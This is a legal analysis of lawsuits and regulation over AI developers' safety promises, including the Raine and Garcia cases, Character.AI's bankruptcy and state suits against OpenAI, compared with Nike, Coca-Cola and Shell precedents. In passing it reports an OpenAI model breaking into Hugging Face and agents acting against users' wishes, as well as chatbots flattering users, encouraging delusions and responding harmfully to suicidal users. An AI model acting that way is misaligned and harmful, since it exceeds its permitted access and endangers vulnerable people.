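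On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in a blog post that its safeguards could be "less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of a model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grew. The post appeared four months after Adam's death and said only that OpenAI had learned this "over time". The Raines allege that it found out either in testing before the launch or in the months afterwards, and they will need internal documents to establish when OpenAI learned of the problem.

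The February 2025 Model Spec is better evidence on timing because OpenAI published it while Adam was using ChatGPT. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that the assistant might cause harm simply by following a user's instructions, for example by explaining how to self-harm.

Knowing about a type of risk is different from knowing that a particular user is in danger. OpenAI relies on this distinction in a Florida case in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The Raines can answer a similar argument by pointing to the 377 flagged messages. OpenAI could still reply that no employee had seen them, but the jury might then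 ask why its software detected the danger and did nothing about it.

### Setting the standard of care

In a negligence case, the jury decides what a reasonable company would have done, and a developer's own safety rules can inform that decision. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that an organisation's safety rules are admissible on the question of due care. Such rules suggest that the people who know the work best consider a precaution practical.

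A plaintiff who shows that a company broke its own rule must still prove that reasonable care required the precaution the company skipped and that skipping it caused the injury. A company may have set itself a higher standard than the law requires, so the jury can conclude that it broke its own rule but was careful enough.

The Raines use an abandoned rule in this way, arguing that a reasonable company would have kept the earlier refusals and that OpenAI could have done so, since ChatGPT still refused requests for copyrighted song lyrics. It is not enough for OpenAI to answer that the Model Spec had replaced the old rule, because a company does not lower its legal duty of care by lowering its own standards. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the attorney general can hold a developer only to the framework it chose to write.

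### Proving that somebody was misled

A claim for misrepresentation generally requires a false statement of fact, a person who reasonably relied on it, and a resulting loss. Fraud also requires proof that the company knew the statement was false or made it recklessly. Puffery, such as a general assurance that a company cares about safety, does not count as a statement of fact.

The Raines make this argument under the Unfair Competition Law. They say OpenAI marketed GPT-4o as safe while hiding what it could do, and that parents would rely on such assurances when deciding whether to let their children use it. But in that part of the complaint they do not identify any statement that Adam or his parents read and relied on. California courts normally require a private plaintiff who alleges deception to show personal reliance, even if the advertising was likely to mislead many others.

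The Unfair Competition Law also limits what the Raines can win. They must show a loss of money or property, and they cite Adam's monthly ChatGPT subscription. The law allows repayment and court orders but not damages for his death. The orders are probably more important to them than repayment. They want the court to make OpenAI verify users' ages, end conversations about suicide methods automatically, and submit to quarterly audits by an independent monitor. If they succeeded, OpenAI would be bound by a court order instead of a policy it can change at any time.

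### Does this discourage companies from publishing policies?

The Raines could quote OpenAI's rules in detail before either side exchanged internal documents because OpenAI had published them. If OpenAI had kept the rules private, the family's lawyers would have had much less to work with at the start. As with SB 53, lawyers might therefore advise developers to promise less.

Courts have long worried that companies' own safety rules will be treated as legal duties. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle at a store, and the trial judge told the jury it could treat the company's manual as evidence of what the company regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. It reasoned that a company can choose to do more than the law requires, and should be able to follow best practices without becoming legally bound by them. *Dillenbeck* is compatible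 with that concern as long as the jury understands that the rules are only evidence.

California also bars plaintiffs from proving negligence by showing that a company improved its product after an accident, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. This rule should stop the Raines from using the parental controls that OpenAI introduced in September 2025 to prove negligence. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the rule does not apply to strict liability, reasoning that a mass manufacturer was unlikely to leave a product dangerous to avoid creating such evidence.

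A developer that publishes no safety statements can still be sued over a defective design, and the plaintiff can obtain its internal rules and test results during the case. Having no rule about suicidal users would itself look careless. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has also required operators of companion chatbots to publish details of how they prevent suicidal content.

Misrepresentation claims discourage companies from being open the most, because they depend on what a company told the public, and defective design claims do so the least, because they depend on what it built. Liability probably won't stop developers from publishing safety policies, but it gives them a reason to make those policies vaguer. Judges can reduce that incentive by letting juries see a safety policy while telling them clearly that breaking it is not automatically negligent.

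### Garcia and the free speech defence

Before a jury considers any of these questions, a chatbot company can argue that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. Character Technologies made this argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Its app, Character.AI, lets people talk to AI characters, some modelled on fictional or famous people. Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, became attached to one of the characters and died by suicide. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

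Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive speech, whatever its source, and compared the app with films, songs and video games that courts had protected in earlier suits over suicides. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the app's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

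Conway also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, and not the ideas in the conversations. That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because a tendency to flatter users comes from its design but appears only in its words.

Conway left open the possibility that chatbot output can be protected speech, and her ruling does not bind California state judges. If another court did treat the output as speech, safety statements would become more important to plaintiffs, because a family could still sue over misleading commercial claims the company had made about its product.

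Garcia's case never reached a verdict. Court filings in January 2026 showed that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. The company had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

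A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. An injured user must then submit a claim and usually joins the unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. The user keeps the right to have a federal district court, rather than the bankruptcy judge, try an injury or wrongful death claim. But winning may be worth little if the company has no money left, unless insurance covers the claim. A family still waiting for money under an earlier settlement could also end up among the unsecured creditors.

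The pause normally covers only the bankrupt company, so plaintiffs can continue against other defendants, such as Google or the founders. It also doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer protection laws, although the state can't collect money from the company outside the bankruptcy. Kentucky, which sued Character Technologies in January 2026, could therefore still seek an order about how the app treats children.

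At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won Character.AI's app, brand and AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bid as more than $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash portion was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for some of Character.AI's legal claims. Together the two bids are close to the minimum figure for Character.AI's debts, so unsecured creditors may recover something but cannot count on being paid in full.

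The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the judge agrees, people injured before the sale will generally have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. The new owner would still be liable for injuries it causes itself. The court scheduled a hearing on the sales for 7 and 8 December.

The old company's safety promises do not automatically bind the buyer. The announcement describes Smirks and Pangs as "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of Character.AI, which is probably too vague to enforce. The announcement's statement that no accounts or data of users under 18 will transfer is much firmer because it is a term of the sale. The bankruptcy judge could strengthen it further by writing it into the order approving the deal.

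State attorneys general had pressed for this kind of protection. Two days after the filing, a group of them told the judge that the sale must address the safety of minors and the privacy of users' chats, as Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale* reported. Bankruptcy law gave them some support on privacy. If a bankrupt company has promised customers not to transfer their personal data, the judge must specifically approve any sale that breaks the promise, after an independent privacy expert has had a chance to advise. Bankruptcy law has no equivalent rule for a promise about how a chatbot will treat a suicidal user.

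### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, particularly to parents. The complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They describe ChatGPT giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging delusions, as well as its responses to suicidal users. Florida had brought similar claims in June.

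The attorneys general accuse OpenAI of largely abandoning its nonprofit status, breaking a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, and giving its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that made it look suitable for children. They also cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that OpenAI's agents can act against a user's wishes. Iowa makes a separate claim about how the company tested the agents.

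These promises would not be equally useful in court. A misleading age rating could easily matter to consumers, because a parent may well use the rating to decide whether to allow an app. The research pledge is easier to check, since the Raines' complaint describes it as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, but few parents would have chosen ChatGPT because of it. The nonprofit claim would be even harder to use, because OpenAI publicly announced its changes of structure.

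An attorney general has less to prove than the Raines do, because state consumer protection laws generally let the state sue over misleading claims without showing that a particular user relied on them or that they caused a particular death. The states can therefore get a ruling on OpenAI's safety statements even if some of the families lose on causation. But with similar claims before courts in nine states, judges could reach different conclusions about the same statement.

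Recent cases against social media companies suggest that juries may be receptive. Bloomberg Government's *ANALYSIS: Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) noted that verdicts in New Mexico and California in March 2026 held prominent platforms liable for harm to minors. A chatbot company may find it harder to blame other people for harmful content, since its own model generates the replies. But Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the states' accusations resemble those against Meta, which reached a settlement in August. If OpenAI settles too, the states could obtain new safeguards for children without any court deciding whether its earlier promises were false.

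## When courts have enforced companies' public pledges: Nike, Walmart, Coca-Cola and Shell

The states suing OpenAI over its safety claims are making a kind of argument that courts have already considered in cases about factories and plastic bottles. In the American cases, plaintiffs without a contract with the company have had more success arguing that it deceived its customers than arguing that it had a duty to outsiders to keep its promises.

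### A promise in somebody else's contract

In the Ninth Circuit case *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), factory workers tried to enforce Walmart's code of conduct for suppliers. Walmart had included the code, called "Standards for Suppliers", in its contracts with foreign suppliers since 1992. The code required suppliers to follow local laws and industry standards on pay, hours, forced labour, child labour and discrimination. It also said that Walmart or its agent "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection of production facilities", to implement and monitor the standards.

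Workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Walmart in California in 2005. They alleged that Walmart knew its suppliers often broke its code of conduct for suppliers, that only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that it pressured inspectors to write good reports. They also alleged that its low prices and short deadlines forced suppliers to break the code. The appeals judges upheld the dismissal even assuming these claims were true.

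The workers argued that they were third-party beneficiaries, meaning people whom the parties to a contract intended to benefit and who can therefore enforce it. The judges concluded that Walmart had reserved a right to inspect its suppliers but had not promised them that it would. The sentence about inspections appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the same paragraph let Walmart cancel the orders of a supplier that broke the code. It set no consequence for Walmart if it failed to inspect. The suppliers had promised decent conditions, but the workers could not enforce that promise against Walmart.

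This interpretation gives little weight to the word "will", since a company that wanted only the right to inspect could have written "may". But it makes commercial sense, because a supplier is unlikely to have bargained for more inspections of its own factory.

The workers' other claims failed for similar reasons. Walmart was not their employer because it did not direct their daily work. It was not liable for negligence, because it had never undertaken to protect them and any inspections it made were voluntary. Their claim for unjust enrichment failed because they had no previous relationship with the company, whereas Musk could at least show that his money had gone to OpenAI.

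Similarly, AI developers' usage policies often let the developer suspend a customer who breaks the rules. If a customer used a model to defraud a stranger, the developer could cite *Doe v. Wal-Mart* to argue that its right to suspend the customer did not create a duty to the victim. The victim would need another basis for suing, such as a defect in the model.

### Statements made to sell a product

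Marc Kasky, a California resident, accused Nike of misleading the people who bought its shoes, so he did not have to prove that the company owed its factory workers anything.

From 1996, news reports alleged that workers making Nike products earned less than the legal minimum wage, worked illegal overtime, suffered physical and sexual abuse, and handled toxic chemicals without proper protection. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities, according to the California Supreme Court's decision in *Kasky v. Nike, Inc* (2002). The company said that the workers earned on average double the local minimum wage, received free meals and health care, and were protected from abuse. It also bought full-page newspaper advertisements for a report it had commissioned from Andrew Young, a former US ambassador, who had found no evidence of illegal or unsafe conditions.

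Nike argued that these statements were part of a public debate about globalisation and so had full First Amendment protection. Two lower courts agreed. But if the statements were commercial speech, the First Amendment would not protect any that were false or misleading, because states may ban deceptive advertising outright.

The state Supreme Court ruled against Nike, 4–3. The majority looked at the speaker, the intended audience and the content of the message. Nike was a business addressing buyers and people who might influence them, such as journalists, and it was making factual claims about its own operations to promote sales. In a letter to one newspaper, Nike's director of communications encouraged shoppers to remember that the company was "the industry's leader in improving factory conditions". The majority reasoned that Nike could easily check facts about its own factories, and that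 it would keep speaking even if it had to be accurate, because it wanted to sell shoes.

The dissenting judges thought that Nike deserved full protection because it was answering criticism on a matter of public concern. Their objection is reasonable, since Nike's critics had more legal room for error than Nike did. The majority answered that Nike could still say whatever it liked about globalisation or the responsibilities of companies, as long as it told the truth about its own factories.

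The same distinction could apply to AI developers. Amodei's essay on autonomous weapons was mostly political argument, but a claim that Claude had passed a particular test would look commercial if Anthropic used it to attract customers. Safety frameworks are harder to classify because developers write them for governments and researchers as well as buyers. A plaintiff would want evidence that the developer's sales staff had used the framework to win business.

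Nobody established whether Nike's statements were false. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nike Can’t Just Say It, Court Rules*, lawyers thought Nike might have to give up some of its California profits if Kasky won at trial. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it. Nike then settled by paying $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, which monitors factories.

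Kasky sued Nike on behalf of the public without having lost anything himself. California voters barred such suits in 2004, so the Raine family has to show that it lost money or property in its suit against OpenAI.

### Aspirations and puffery

Nike's statements were about current conditions, but companies often call statements about their values or plans puffery, meaning sales talk that the law allows because reasonable people don't rely on it. For example, a customer couldn't win a lawsuit against a diner over the slogan "World's Best Cup of Coffee".

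This kind of defence worked for Hewlett-Packard (HP). The company had promoted its ethics code after a 2006 scandal in which its investigators obtained the phone records of directors and journalists under false pretences. The chief executive, Mark Hurd, wrote in the code's preface that HP wanted to be known for its ethical leadership. Hurd resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had submitted inaccurate expense reports to hide a personal relationship with a contractor. HP's share price fell, and a union retirement fund sued for securities fraud.

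Justia's *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017) concerns whether shareholders can sue when a chief executive breaks an ethics code after publicly praising the company's high standards. The Ninth Circuit ruled against the shareholder fund that sued. It called such a code "inherently aspirational" because it describes how employees should behave, not how they always do. The judges feared that otherwise almost any misconduct by an executive could become securities fraud, since most listed companies have an ethics code. They also doubted that the code would have affected a reasonable investor's decisions, partly because federal rules already push companies to publish one.

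Coca-Cola was less successful in *Earth Island Institute v. The Coca-Cola Company* (2024), which was heard by the D.C. Court of Appeals. This is Washington's local appeals court, not the federal D.C. Circuit that heard Anthropic's case. Coca-Cola had said it would make all its packaging recyclable by 2025 and use at least 50% recycled material by 2030. By 2030, it also planned to help collect and recycle a bottle or can for every one it sold. It also made vaguer statements, such as "Scaling sustainability solutions and partnering with others is a focus of ours."

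Earth Island, an environmental group, alleged that Coca-Cola produced 2.9 million tonnes of plastic waste a year and had no serious plan to meet these targets. It also alleged that Coca-Cola was misleading consumers about how much recycling could achieve, since only 8.7% of recyclable plastic in the United States is recycled. The trial judge dismissed the case because the statements were aspirational, but the appeals court reversed.

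The court's main reason was that when a company announces a target, consumers may reasonably assume that it currently intends to take steps that could reach it. The judges compared Coca-Cola to a man who assures his wife that he is doing what it takes to lose weight but hasn't changed his habits. She can say he deceived her if he never intended to try, but not merely because he stays heavy. Similarly, Earth Island could not win just by showing that Coca-Cola missed a target.

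The judges also ruled that a statement isn't protected just because it is vague. They rejected the reasoning of a federal appeals court that had let a bakery describe bread as "local" in Utah even though it baked the bread outside the state. They wrote that "local" has a range of meanings but that some claims fit none of them. They thought a jury should decide whether a statement is puffery in all but the clearest cases. They also allowed Earth Island to rely on several statements together if consumers were likely to see them together.

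The cases against HP and Coca-Cola had different results partly because the plaintiffs sued under different laws. Investors who sue for securities fraud must describe the alleged fraud in detail and show strong signs that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Washington, D.C.'s consumer law covers statements with a "tendency to mislead", even if nobody intended to mislead and nobody was misled, and it allows public interest groups to sue for consumers. Coca-Cola's pledges were also more precise than HP's code. Earth Island, which sued Coca-Cola, cited a survey in which 47% of consumers said they wanted to buy from environmentally conscious retailers, which helped show that the pledges mattered.

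The appeals court did not decide whether Coca-Cola had misled anyone. Its 2024 decision is the latest entry on the Climate Litigation Database's page for *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola Co*. In December 2024, Coca-Cola announced looser targets, including 35% to 40% recycled material in its main packaging by 2035. Earth Island had asked for orders about statements Coca-Cola was still making, not damages for old ones, so the new targets may have left the trial judge with less to decide.

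### What makes a pledge enforceable

These cases suggest that a pledge is easiest to enforce if it is specific, describes a present fact or practice, and matters to the people who hear it. It also helps if the plaintiff relied on the pledge and the company was not free to change it.

Specific statements are easier to prove false. A plaintiff could use wage records to test Nike's claim that its workers earned double the minimum wage, but no record could disprove HP's claim that it wanted to be known for ethical leadership. When a specific statement is about the future, the plaintiff has to prove what the company intended when making it. That usually requires internal evidence, such as the private notes in which OpenAI's Greg Brockman doubted that he could honestly promise to keep the company a nonprofit.

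Whether a safety statement matters depends on the audience. A person using a chatbot to plan meals may not care how the developer tests whether its models will help with biological weapons. A bank deciding whether to give the developer's agents access to its systems would care a great deal about statements on cybersecurity.

How much reliance and revision matter depends on the type of claim. A private plaintiff in California normally has to show reliance, but a public interest group in Washington, D.C. does not. A company's freedom to revise its pledge is a better defence against a claim that it owed the plaintiff a duty than against a claim of deception.

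### Three statements by AI developers

Anthropic's February 2026 statement about its roadmap of safety goals would probably be unenforceable, because the company said expressly that the goals were not "hard commitments". A plaintiff could use the Coca-Cola decision to argue that Anthropic never meant to pursue them. The company also promised to grade its own progress in public, and publishing a false grade would be a much better basis for a lawsuit than missing a goal.

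OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework not to release a "High" capability model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. This promise is a borderline case. A court could easily establish when OpenAI released a model and whether it had classified the model as High. But "sufficiently" leaves a lot to the judgment of OpenAI's staff, and OpenAI also reserved some freedom to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model. A plaintiff would have a fairly good case if OpenAI released a High model without reviewing its safeguards at all, and a poor one if OpenAI reviewed them and reached a debatable conclusion. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was closer to the second, since OpenAI said its experts had considered whether the extra safeguards applied.

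OpenAI said in November 2026 that it now trains its frontier models without an internet connection. There is no evidence that this is false, but if it were, a claim over this statement would be the most likely to succeed, because it describes a current practice that an engineer could check. Business customers also have an obvious reason to care about it after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. An ordinary ChatGPT subscriber might still struggle to prove that they paid for the service because of the statement, but a government agency would not have to prove that anyone did.

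### The Federal Trade Commission's power over deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the broadest power of any federal agency over misleading business claims. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that a particular customer relied on the claim. Private individuals cannot sue under section 5.

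The FTC has already used this power to enforce voluntary promises about privacy. Companies began publishing privacy policies in the 1990s, often without any law requiring them to, and the agency treated a broken policy as deception. In 2020 it accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption for video calls while providing a weaker kind. It also brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to comply with voluntary programmes for transferring personal data from Europe. A developer that falsely says it is keeping its 2023 White House commitments could face the same kind of case.

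A first violation often costs a company little. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of getting refunds through the courts. The FTC can still order the company to stop, and its settlements typically last 20 years. Violating one can be very expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to resolve alleged violations of a 2012 order about its privacy promises.

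In September 2024 the FTC also announced five cases about AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Two months later it accused Evolv, which makes AI-powered security scanners, of exaggerating how well they detected weapons in places such as schools. That case was about safety, but it concerned the accuracy of a product rather than the dangers of the AI itself.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and what they tell parents about the risks. The FTC did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, and it does not appear to have brought a case over a frontier developer's safety framework.

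The law would probably allow the FTC to bring such a case, but its leaders may not want to. In December 2025 they cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's policy of removing obstacles to AI. State attorneys general currently seem more likely to act. They can use their states' consumer protection laws, and California's attorney general can also use SB 53's ban on false statements.

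### Claims by investors

Investors can sue under federal securities law if a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about an important fact and they lost money as a result. They don't always have to prove that they read the misleading statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed judges to presume that investors in a well-developed market rely on public statements, because the share price reflects them. This could help a shareholder who never read an AI developer's safety framework, as long as the share price fell when the truth came out.

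Tesla shareholders brought a suit of this kind, *Morand v. Tesla*, in August 2025, accusing the company and Elon Musk of hiding how dangerous its self-driving technology was. Tesla had begun offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, that June. Videos showed cars speeding, braking suddenly and mounting a curb, and Tesla's shares fell about 6% over two days. The suit concerns safety claims about AI, but those claims are about how well a product drives, which is easier to measure than how carefully a developer manages catastrophic risk.

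No securities suit from 2025 or 2026 over a frontier developer's safety framework appears to be public. If investors brought one, the developer would probably cite the HP decision and call its framework aspirational. That defence would be convincing for a general statement that safety comes first, but much weaker for a statement that specific safeguards were already in place, because investors could check the latter against the company's records.

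A developer takes a greater risk if it repeats such statements when it first offers shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who bought those shares can sue the company over a material false statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. Before the shares go on sale, the company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to compare its safety framework with what its engineers do.

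### Shell and a duty without a number

Dutch judges have considered whether a company must reduce a global danger even if it never promised to. The environmental group Milieudefensie and several allies sued Shell to make it cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030. They relied on a general duty of care in Dutch law, which judges interpret partly in light of human rights. A district court in The Hague ordered the cut in 2021.

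The Hague Court of Appeal (2024) overturned that order but agreed that Shell had a duty to reduce its emissions. It also rejected Shell's argument that only legislators could impose such a duty, so Shell's compliance with existing climate laws was not enough by itself.

Shell's own public target helped it win the appeal. The company had said that by 2030 it would halve the emissions from its operations and from the energy it buys, compared with 2016. Both sides accepted that this went further than the 45% cut Milieudefensie wanted for those emissions. Milieudefensie objected that Shell had weakened its targets before. The judges replied that Shell had put this target in its business plan and in filings with American securities regulators, and had already cut these emissions by 31%. They saw no sign that Shell was about to break its duty, so they had no reason to order the cut.

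Most of the dispute was about the emissions from customers burning Shell's oil and gas. The judges accepted that the world needed to cut emissions by about 45%, but they could not work out Shell's share. If Shell sold gas to a factory that had been burning coal, its own emissions would rise while the world's might fall. Experts estimated that the cuts needed by 2030 ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The judges refused to turn any of these changing forecasts into a legal limit for one company.

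A court would have a similar problem if asked to decide how dangerous an AI model may become before its developer must stop training it, because experts disagree about the threshold. If the developer has published its own threshold, the judge can at least compare its conduct with that. But the developer could cite its framework, as Shell cited its target, to argue that it is already being careful and does not need a court order.

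The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. It is reviewing whether the lower court applied the law correctly and explained its reasoning adequately (Insurance Journal (2026)). Milieudefensie's lawyer, Roger Cox, argued that the appeal judges drew on a broad range of sources to find that Shell had a duty, but looked only for scientific consensus when deciding what that duty required (Milieudefensie (2026)). The criticism is fair, since judges routinely decide what reasonable care requires when experts disagree, though setting a percentage by which a global company must cut emissions takes more precision than deciding whether a driver was going too fast. Shell maintains that the appeal ruling was right for the Netherlands, energy security and the global energy transition.

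The case was still pending in October, according to Donovan's *Big Oil on Trial* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts an opinion from an independent adviser to the court by early 2027 and a judgment in the second or third quarter. Milieudefensie has meanwhile prepared a second case over Shell's plans to produce and sell more gas. In its Dutch summary of the claim, Milieudefensie (2026) argues that those plans conflict with the duty the appeal judges recognised in 2024.

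### The European rule on codes of conduct

European Union law deals with broken pledges more directly. Under Article 6(2)(b) of Directive 2005/29, the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, a business can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it has agreed to follow. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, not aspirational, and the business must have told consumers, in its marketing or otherwise, that the code binds it. The breach must also be likely to make an average consumer take a decision, such as buying the product, that they would not otherwise have taken.

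HP's ethics code would probably fail the first condition. Nike might have met the conditions if it had joined an industry code on factory wages, told shoppers it was bound by the code, and then violated it.

For AI developers, this rule would most obviously apply to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025. If either company advertised that it followed the code and then broke a firm commitment in it, a consumer authority could try to use the rule. The rule would be harder to apply to a company's own safety framework, because the directive defines a code as an agreement or set of rules for traders who undertake to follow it. That definition fits a shared industry code better than a document that one company writes and revises for itself. The authority could still use the directive's general ban on misleading statements.

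Since September 2026, the EU has had a stricter rule for environmental promises. A business that makes claims to consumers about its future environmental performance must have a detailed public plan with measurable targets and deadlines, and an independent expert must regularly check its progress. Coca-Cola would need such a plan to advertise its 2035 packaging targets to European consumers. The rule does not cover AI safety, so a developer can announce a future safety goal without such a plan.

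## Owners against mission: eBay v. Newmark, benefit corporations and Ben & Jerry's

An investor who sues for securities fraud accuses the company of misleading people, but an owner can also complain that the directors were honest but chose wrongly between profit and mission. One shareholder might sue to make a developer drop a costly safety commitment, and another to make it keep one. American courts usually leave that choice to the directors, so owners have more influence through their votes than through lawsuits.

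### Ford's dividends and craigslist's poison pill

The Ford Motor Company paid $41 million in special dividends between 1911 and 1915. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, then stopped them. He wanted to build a huge new plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. He said his ambition was to employ more people and spread the benefits of industry as widely as possible. John and Horace Dodge, who owned 10% of the company and had started a rival car business, sued for a larger dividend and to stop the expansion.

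In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered a dividend of about $19 million. It wrote that a business exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors cannot run it mainly to benefit other people. But the court let Ford build his plant and set his prices, because "judges are not business experts". Lower prices could easily have been good business, since they would sell more cars, but Ford hurt his case by talking as if the company was making too much money.

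The leading modern case comes from Delaware, where Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are incorporated. It concerned craigslist, a classified advertising site that charged only for job advertisements in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and chief executive, James Buckmaster, saw it as a community service and made little effort to increase its profits. In 2004 eBay bought 28.4% of the company under an agreement that allowed eBay to compete with craigslist, and in 2007 eBay launched a rival site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster, who owned the rest of the shares, responded with three measures, as Chandler recounted in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster* (2010).

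Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which made it hard for eBay to buy more shares or sell its stake as a single block. They staggered the elections to the three-member board so that eBay could no longer choose a director on its own. They also offered new shares to any shareholder who gave craigslist the first chance to buy their existing ones. Both men accepted and eBay refused, which cut eBay's stake to 24.9%.

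The two men said the poison pill would protect craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Chancellor William Chandler of the Delaware Court of Chancery did not believe them and found that they had wanted to punish eBay for competing. He admired their wish to serve communities, but he also rejected the argument in principle, because they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay. He held that they therefore had to promote the company's value for its stockholders: "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the poison pill and the share offer but let the staggered board stand.

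Chandler did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and eBay had not asked him to. He wrote that courts would not question directors' rational judgments about how higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture might ultimately benefit stockholders. Newmark and Buckmaster could therefore keep running an almost free site. They lost because they tried to restrict what future owners could do and could not show how this related to the company's value.

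### The business judgment rule

The business judgment rule is the presumption that directors informed themselves before making a decision, acted in good faith and honestly believed the decision was best for the company. If the presumption holds, a Delaware judge will uphold any decision that has a "rational business purpose". A shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, did not inform themselves or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair.

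In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs baseball team sued because its president, Philip Wrigley, refused to install lights for night games. Every other major league team had lights, and the Cubs were losing money. Wrigley allegedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would spoil the neighbourhood. An Illinois appeals court dismissed the case, reasoning that a worse neighbourhood might eventually hurt the team.

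An AI developer can usually find a better business reason than that for a safety commitment. Holding back a dangerous model may prevent lawsuits, keep employees who care about safety and reassure cautious customers. Some investors agree. Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and several investment groups were among the supporters who took part in Anthropic's Washington case against the Pentagon's designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket.

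Directors of an ordinary company have less freedom when they sell it. Under *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), once they have decided to sell control for cash, they must seek the best price reasonably available. In Ortutay's Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. He said Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to run a public forum. An AI developer organized as an ordinary company could lose its safety mission in the same way.

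### What Delaware's benefit corporation law requires

Unlike the board of an ordinary corporation, the board of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter (*Duties of directors*, Delaware Code, 2026). The statute does not assign weights to these interests. Anthropic is one such corporation, and its charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

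The same section protects directors in two ways. They owe no duty to the people the mission is supposed to benefit, and they satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not so unreasonable that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is close to a statutory business judgment rule, except that directors no longer have to connect the decision to profit. The law would have made it much easier for Newmark and Buckmaster to defend their culture, but it would not have excused a plan to punish eBay.

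The Delaware Code (2024) also provides that owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to balance the interests is not treated as acting in bad faith or disloyally under two rules that let a company shield its directors from paying damages. A developer could therefore make its directors more accountable by writing that into its charter.

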